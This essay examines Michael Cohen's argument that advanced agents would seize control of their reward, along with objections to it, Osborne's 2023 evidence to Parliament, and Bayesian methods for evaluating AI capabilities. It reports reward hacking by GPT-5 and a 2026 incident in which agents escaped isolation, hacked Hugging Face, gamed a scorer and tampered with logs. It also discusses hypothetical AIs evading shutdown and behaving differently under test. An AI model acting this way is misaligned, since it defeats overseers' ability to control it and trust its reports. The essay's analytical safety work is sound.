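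In his essay, Cohen adds an approach that the paper had missed and admits a gap in the original argument. The argument requires that the agent be able to test one model against the other, which it can no longer do if it stops seeing its reward. Cohen covered this case by treating an impossible test as having infinite cost, though he said that a separate assumption would have been clearer. An agent in this position would hedge by guarding a piece of paper with a 1 on it and also trying to make the world as good as possible, which would be much better for people.

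### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The argument assumes that an advanced agent tries to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed that in a post called *Reward is not the optimization target*, which the hosts put to Cohen. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a program, strengthening whatever led to a high score. The trained program may have learned to play well, or to be helpful, without any representation of reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible.

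Cohen replied with a thought experiment in which an agent plays a series of new video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to watch the score, work out what raises it, and do that. So it already treats certain observations as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with those observations. Cohen doesn't object to describing a chess program as just trying to win at chess. In his terms, that program has a huge bias in favour of the box model, and the question is whether more general agents would have one too. He also thinks it very unlikely that anything could get far more reward than a person in all sorts of settings without trying to.

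Cohen points out that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have actually lived, so it has not had time to adapt to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good world-model could test a program on imagined situations like this before they occur. He adds that humans have many innate drives, so our lack of interest in maximising reward shows little about systems that learn through reward alone.

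Commenters on the essay were not persuaded. One described a monk who understands that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. The monk has a good hypothesis about where reward comes from but doesn't act on it. Another argued that someone who loves video games doesn't want points from cheating, so being good at games is not the same as maximising the score. Cohen replied to the first commenter that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter, because the argument still applies if the agent pursues reward as a means to something else.

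That answer works for an agent that is pursuing reward, but the monk isn't. The video games show that a capable agent must be able to learn from a score when it needs to, but not that it will treat its own reward that way everywhere else. Cohen connects the two by arguing that an agent which finds the strategy useful in games would try it elsewhere and find it useful there too. That could happen, but it is a guess about how training generalises, and much of the argument depends on it.

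The commenter who brought up the monk also accepted that, even if the objection is right, an agent might seize control of the reward process to stop training from changing its goals.

### Cohen's figure of 39%

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize from the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation that had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. He estimated humanity's chance of survival by listing the ways he thought it might survive and adding up generous probabilities for them.

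| Route to survival | Cohen's generous estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Governments ban dangerous kinds of advanced AI and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A group stops everyone else without all governments' consent, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A group does so using a very advanced AI that avoids the argument | 13% |
| Hardly anyone builds such agents carelessly, even where it is legal | 3% |
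| People do build them carelessly, but at least one assumption fails every time | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. The figure is Cohen's alone. It is conditional on someone deploying human-level AI by 2070, and it covers a catastrophe at any later time. He chose the estimates to favour survival, so it isn't his best guess.

The result depends heavily on the last route. Someone who took the dispute about reward seriously might give it 50% instead of 10%. The routes would then add up to 101%, and the calculation would no longer give a minimum risk. Cohen introduced the essay by stressing that professional computer scientists had certified the underlying argument as valid through peer review, but the reviewers had not reviewed these probabilities. Several readers reasonably disliked this appeal to peer review, since reviewers can miss mistakes.

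### A philosopher's critique of a related argument

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the more general claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, but he doesn't discuss the 2022 paper. His main target is a set of theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues, who proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an optimal agent keeps its options open and so avoids being shut down. Thorstad objects that counting possible goals reveals little about the goals an agent will actually have. For example, it was possible for him to be someone who enjoys robbing old ladies, but he never came close to being that person.

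This objection largely doesn't apply to the 2022 argument. Cohen and his co-authors start with one way of training an agent and try to derive the goal it would end up with, rather than counting goals.

Thorstad's other points apply better here. He notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The agent with the camera has no other aims, and whether real systems will be like that again depends on what training produces. Thorstad thinks language models give some grounds for optimism. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but not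 how a model would act over several days of work towards a target score, when nobody is asking it about ethics.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The same review suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Such cheating, usually called reward hacking, fits Cohen's account, but it fits Turner's just as well, because the model may simply have picked up the habit of taking shortcuts if they earned reward in training.

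An incident in July 2026 is more informative. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, and many joined a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive the investigators reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

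This bears on the first four assumptions. The agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score, put a lot of effort into finding out, and treated the scoring machinery as something they could influence. They also evidently didn't find investigating too burdensome. This behavior is hard to explain as a habit of taking shortcuts and is quite close to what Cohen had described. But a test score is not necessarily the reward that shaped a model in training, and the agents may have pursued it because they thought the task was to get a high score. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

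The incident provides almost no evidence for the last two assumptions, since breaking into a company's systems is far from holding off all of humanity. Cohen had told Hear This Idea he doubted that agents too weak to take over the world would do anything that looked bad, because people would then shut them off. But the agents of July 2026 were far too weak to take over the world and misbehaved anyway, leaving more than 70,000 messages for investigators to read. Real systems may therefore start interfering with their scores earlier and much less cautiously than the theory predicts, which at least gives people a chance to notice.

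## The 2023 evidence to Parliament and Osborne's position since

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Osborne and Cohen were the first witnesses in a House of Commons inquiry into how Britain should govern AI. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, had asked ChatGPT to suggest questions for such an inquiry. Its suggestions were strikingly close to the committee's own. Cohen attended in person and Osborne joined by video from east Asia.

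MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Cohen and Osborne 54 questions, according to the transcript. Cohen spoke mostly about superhuman AI, while Osborne focused mostly on AI that already existed and warned of catastrophe in only a few of her answers.

### Osborne on the AI of the day

At question 9, Osborne said that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". She gave the example of a puzzle about joining two sheets of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster. She said almost any child would see that the plaster could hold the sheets together, but ChatGPT could not. Today's models would easily solve the puzzle, but it fairly illustrated the gaps she was describing.

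By question 20 she was describing AI as a collaborator that augments human labour, one that can stay vigilant around the clock, run in as many copies as the available computers allow, and work in places such as satellites. She named one occupation that machines were starting to replace, fashion modelling, as she and Frey had predicted. She did not think doctors should use AI for diagnosis immediately, and she reminded the MPs that the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would soon be out of work. She preferred to automate the letters and data entry that take up NHS staff's time.

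She also warned against waiting for AI to solve problems that people could work on now. She called this "bionic duckweed", after the argument for putting off electric transport because someone might one day engineer a weed that could be made into fuel.

Osborne called bias "a huge issue". She attributed part of it to biased data, citing an Amazon hiring algorithm that had favoured men over women with otherwise identical CVs. But she thought clean data would not be enough, because AI pursues the goals people state rather than what they actually want. As an example, she described a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. It went on to rescue more children and receive more steaks, until someone discovered that it was pushing them in.

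Her company, Mind Foundry, was working with the Scottish police to process case reports and pick out names and other details from text. Dawn Butler MP had described an American case in which police jailed an innocent man for a week, and Osborne called that kind of use a no-go area. Later she said the law should ban police from using facial recognition at all. When Graham Stringer MP asked why, she softened her position, saying a ban was something to consider.

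### "The bleak scenario is realistic"

Tracey Crouch MP asked Cohen about the risks at question 28, and he replied that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He simplified the 2022 argument about reward by comparing AI training to training a dog with treats. This works until the dog finds the treat cupboard, he said, whereas a bear in the woods would take the bag of treats.

Osborne's dog and Cohen's dog illustrate different problems. People in Paris were rewarding Osborne's dog for the wrong thing, a problem the 2022 paper set aside. Cohen's dog, once it has found the treat cupboard, can get treats without earning them.

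Cohen thought that regulation could deal with the danger. Governments could target one class of system, agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and leave the rest of AI alone, including programs that only imitate people.

When Clark asked for her perspective at question 37, Osborne began by endorsing "everything that Mr Cohen has said". Taken literally, that includes the prediction that superhuman AI could kill everyone. But it is also the sort of thing a supervisor says about a student in public, and she went straight on to the principles of good governance. She distinguished between which uses of AI to forbid and how well the permitted systems must work, for example how explainable they are or how well they withstand attacks.

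Osborne's approach differs somewhat from Cohen's. She had told the committee earlier that regulators would have to judge each application on its merits. But an agent that acts to gain control of its reward is dangerous whether a hospital or a haulage firm runs it, so judging applications one by one would not be enough to stop it. Her second category, the technical one, could include the kind of design limits Cohen wanted, but she didn't propose any.

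Her answer to question 45 is much better evidence of what she believed. When Aaron Bell MP asked how realistic the bleak vision was, she replied, "I think the bleak scenario is realistic." Her reason was that AI researchers were trying to reproduce the quality that had let humans change the face of the Earth. If they succeeded, she said, the technology would pose as much risk to humans as humans had posed to other species, such as the dodo.

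This argument relies on the record of what happens when a much more capible species arrives, and makes no reference to reward. It has the advantage of not depending on how any particular algorithm works, but it also proves less. Humans arrived on Mauritius with appetites and plans of their own, and the comparison gives no reason to expect that an AI would have any. Osborne needs the 2022 argument, or something like it, to supply that reason. She also did not give a probability, and "as much risk as we have posed to other species" could describe a wide range of them, since most species have survived us so far.

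At question 21, Osborne said there was every reason to expect that AI might match human beings this century and very likely go far beyond them, but that this was not an immediate prospect. Cohen saw a small chance of something like superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take another 60.

Osborne's immediate worry was competition. Google had said it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI, under pressure from OpenAI, and she described a massive arms race between technology firms and between the United States and China. She meant "arms race" literally, because AI can steer drones and interpret satellite images. She wanted governments to rule out such races, adopt the precautionary principle and "play for as much time as we can".

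She was somewhat hopeful because governments had regulated nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades, even though those weapons also offer a strategic advantage. She said similar frameworks might follow if everyone came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous. The comparison is more encouraging about political will than about enforcement, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium, whereas a dangerous algorithm may run on the same chips as a harmless one. Cohen's proposal to define the dangerous designs precisely was partly meant to make such rules workable.

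### Objections

Stephen Metcalfe MP, who said there was nothing artificial or intelligent about AI, asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said that something much smarter than humans would avoid raising alarm while people could still unplug it, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked about testing whether a system behaves the same way every time. Cohen thought testing would not help much against a truly catastrophic risk.

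Bell compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen accepted that the two looked alike at first glance, but said that academics had looked more closely at CERN and found nothing to worry about, while the concern about AI held up more the closer they looked.

That is the right test to apply, but Cohen overstated the result, because AI researchers had looked at the question and were divided. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI 'eliminating the whole human race'* cites a New York University survey from the previous September in which 36% of 327 scientists working with AI thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. That is a minority, but it is far more concern than physicists had about CERN.

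Katherine Fletcher MP, a biologist, suggested making an AI aware that it depends on electricity and maintenance, so that it would know it was "beholden to a higher master". Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule. He said that an AI advanced enough to see that a power failure would frustrate its goals would start to worry about one, which would give it another reason to take control of the power supply.

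Fletcher raised the issue again on 22 February, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned witnesses from Google, Microsoft and BT. She asked about long-term planning algorithms that might decide to remove humans. Hugh Milward of Microsoft said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was and that Microsoft was not developing one. Jen Gennai of Google said she did not share the concern about losing control, because humans design an AI, set its objective and monitor it. Adrian Joseph of BT suggested a framework that defined unacceptable risks, and thought Fletcher's example might fall under it.

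Gennai came closest to disagreeing with Osborne and Cohen, but her reply doesn't answer their argument, because the dog in Paris also had an objective set by humans. Milward's answer is more revealing, since his company had just invested billions in OpenAI, and AI agents that carry out long tasks are now ordinary products.

By then Metcalfe seemed less sure of himself. Milward had said he was excited about the future rather than worried, and that AI would be "a co-pilot, not an autopilot". Metcalfe answered that an AI might decide people were the problem and remove them from the loop, an idea very similar to one he had dismissed as a rabbit hole four weeks earlier. He asked whether anybody was really thinking about how to prevent an AI from doing this.

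The sharpest disagreement was over speed. Joseph agreed with Osborne that there was an arms race, and said it had been going on for 10 or 20 years. He concluded that Britain needed its own large language models to avoid being left behind. The computer scientist Wendy Hall wanted to "keep our foot on the accelerator". Osborne had drawn the opposite conclusion from the race. No one asked Hall or her fellow witness Nigel Shadbolt directly about human extinction, so their evidence is not a judgement on what Osborne said about it.

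In its interim report that August, the committee listed twelve challenges for the governance of AI, including employment and, last on the list, existential risk. Without endorsing the warning, the committee noted that some people thought AI was a major threat to human life, and said that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security.

### What the newspapers printed

The headlines were about extinction, and several reports also confused the two witnesses. The Independent's *'Superhuman AI' could cause human extinction, MPs told* attributed Cohen's remark about AI outfoxing people geopolitically to Osborne. In Sri Lanka, the Sunday Observer's *AI could kill off the human race* (2023) attributed Osborne's lines about the bleak scenario and the dodo to Cohen. *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023), written for Osborne's own college, Exeter,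 dealt mainly with bias, augmentation and the arms race, but attributed Cohen's remark about the treat cupboard to Osborne.

Other changes made her sound more alarmed than she had been. The Independent and The Week both quoted her as saying that AI is a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. In the transcript, she was talking about advanced AI and what governments might manage if they came to share that view of it. The Week also reported her as saying that the bleak scenario was realistic because of the arms race. She had actually compared it with what humans had done to other species, and brought up the arms race in her next answer. On her reasoning, the danger would remain even if the race ended.

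According to the subheading of an article by Tangermann on the technology site Futurism, superhuman AI could kill everyone "in the wrong hands". Cohen had argued nearly the reverse, that the agent would take over no matter who had built it or how good their intentions were.

Two reports preserved more of her evidence. Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* opened with the threat that AI could kill everyone but also mentioned the bionic duckweed. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* covered Osborne at length on competition, labour markets and flexible definitions but left out extinction. Someone who read only that article would have taken her for a critic of careless technology companies. The Independent's coverage made her seem to be predicting catastrophe and omitted her comments on hiring, policing and hospitals.

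### Five years of human persuasion

Bell ended by asking for predictions over five, ten and 20 years. Osborne had already called prediction "a mug's game", but she said she expected AI to automate routine, repetitive work very quickly. She thought it unlikely to compete with humans for some time in work that needs a deep understanding of people, such as leadership, mentoring, negotiation and persuasion. She was confident of this for at least the next five years, that is, until at least January 2028. The Frey–Osborne study had also identified social intelligence as a bottleneck to automation.

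Osborne had told politicians that persuasion was one of the things that made their jobs safe, but that part of her forecast failed a year and a half before the forecast period ended. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading people is not the same as leading or mentoring them, so the rest of her forecast could still hold.

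To her credit, she and Frey used their reappraisal later in 2023 to give up the part of the forecast about social tasks done remotely.

The mistake also bears on her other warning. Cohen had told Bell that the hardest thing to grasp was that AI could become as good at geopolitics as at games, and persuasion would be extremely useful to an AI pursuing its own goals among humans. Osborne had said AI was at least five years from being able to persuade people. If she underestimated how soon that would happen, she may also have underestimated how soon AI would reach human level, which she had said was not an immediate prospect.

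Forecasters have become less relaxed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Both dates fall within Osborne's "this century", a range too wide to be of much use.

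### From warning to measurement

Soon after Osborne's warning, in May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Hinton, whose forecast about radiologists Osborne had cited to MPs as a cautionary example.

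Osborne went on to lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with Robert Trager, a social scientist working on international relations. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, the initiative combines policy analysis with machine learning expertise to help governments develop regulation and international standards for the most advanced AI. She also founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford, which studies the narrower problem of how much anyone can know about an AI system and how to act well given the remaining uncertainty.

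Her current statement for the Future of Life Institute explains why. She is most concerned that the ability to measure AI is falling behind the ability to build it. Capable people disagree about what models can do, and evidence rarely settles the matter because it is scarce and poorly calibrated. Decision-makers rely on scores from fixed tests without knowing how uncertain the scores are or when they stop being valid. In September, Osborne and Fazl Barez, technical director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took this argument to a wider audience in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026). In the summary on the page for the initiative's *Agentic inequality*, they argue that existing instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control, and that better ones offer a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it.

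Osborne wants safety claims to be calibrated, open to audit, and explicit about their assumptions and expiry date. If claims are calibrated, those made with 95% confidence are true about 95% of the time. Claims need an expiry date because developers keep updating their systems, so a claim that was well supported in March may be worthless by August.

Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. Suppose that evaluators measure a dangerous ability on a scale where 80 is the level at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. Their tests put a system at 60, with a standard deviation of 5. They expect the ability to grow by 2 points a month, give or take 3. If the errors are normal and each month's growth is independent, the probability that the system is still below 80 after $t$ months is

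$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{80 - (60 + 2t)}{\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2\,t}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the day of the test, the probability is over 99.99%. After three months it is 97%, and after four it is 94%. So if regulators demand 95% confidence, the claim that the system is below the threshold expires a little before the end of the fourth month. It expires partly because the ability has probably grown and partly because nobody has looked lately.

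Now suppose the evaluators test again after three months, expecting 66, and get 64 with the same margin of error. Bayes' rule combines the two figures, weighted by how certain each is, and gives about 65 with a standard deviation of about 4. The claim is now valid until about five and a half months after the first test. Osborne proposes replacing one-off benchmarking with *sequential Bayesian inference*, which repeats this update as results arrive. The same calculations can help evaluators choose the next test by comparing how much each option would reduce their uncertainty with what it would cost. Choosing tests this way is close to the Bayesian optimisation she has worked on for most of her career.

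The proposal gives some substance to the promises in AI companies' safety policies. Many of these policies say that the company will take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Osborne points out that such a promise is only as good as the monitoring used to decide whether the model has reached it.

But the arithmetic depends on the assumed growth rate. If the ability were growing by 6 points a month instead of 2, the claim in the example would expire in under two months, and evaluators who still assumed 2 points would not know. This is most likely to happen when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, which Osborne considers perhaps the most consequential case. Her background includes changepoint detection, which means spotting from data that a trend has shifted. It can help evaluators notice the change sooner, but it needs some data from after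 the shift, and by then the ability may already have passed the threshold.

A worse difficulty is that a system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Evaluators then measure only its behaviour under test, and more testing makes them more confident in a wrong result. Cohen had raised much the same problem when he told Metcalfe that tests would do little against a catastrophic risk, and a moment later Osborne endorsed everything he had said. Because of this problem, Cohen wanted to regulate how developers design their algorithms. Osborne has still put much of her effort into measurement, but she lists as an open question whether test results can show, even in principle, how a system will behave once people are using it.
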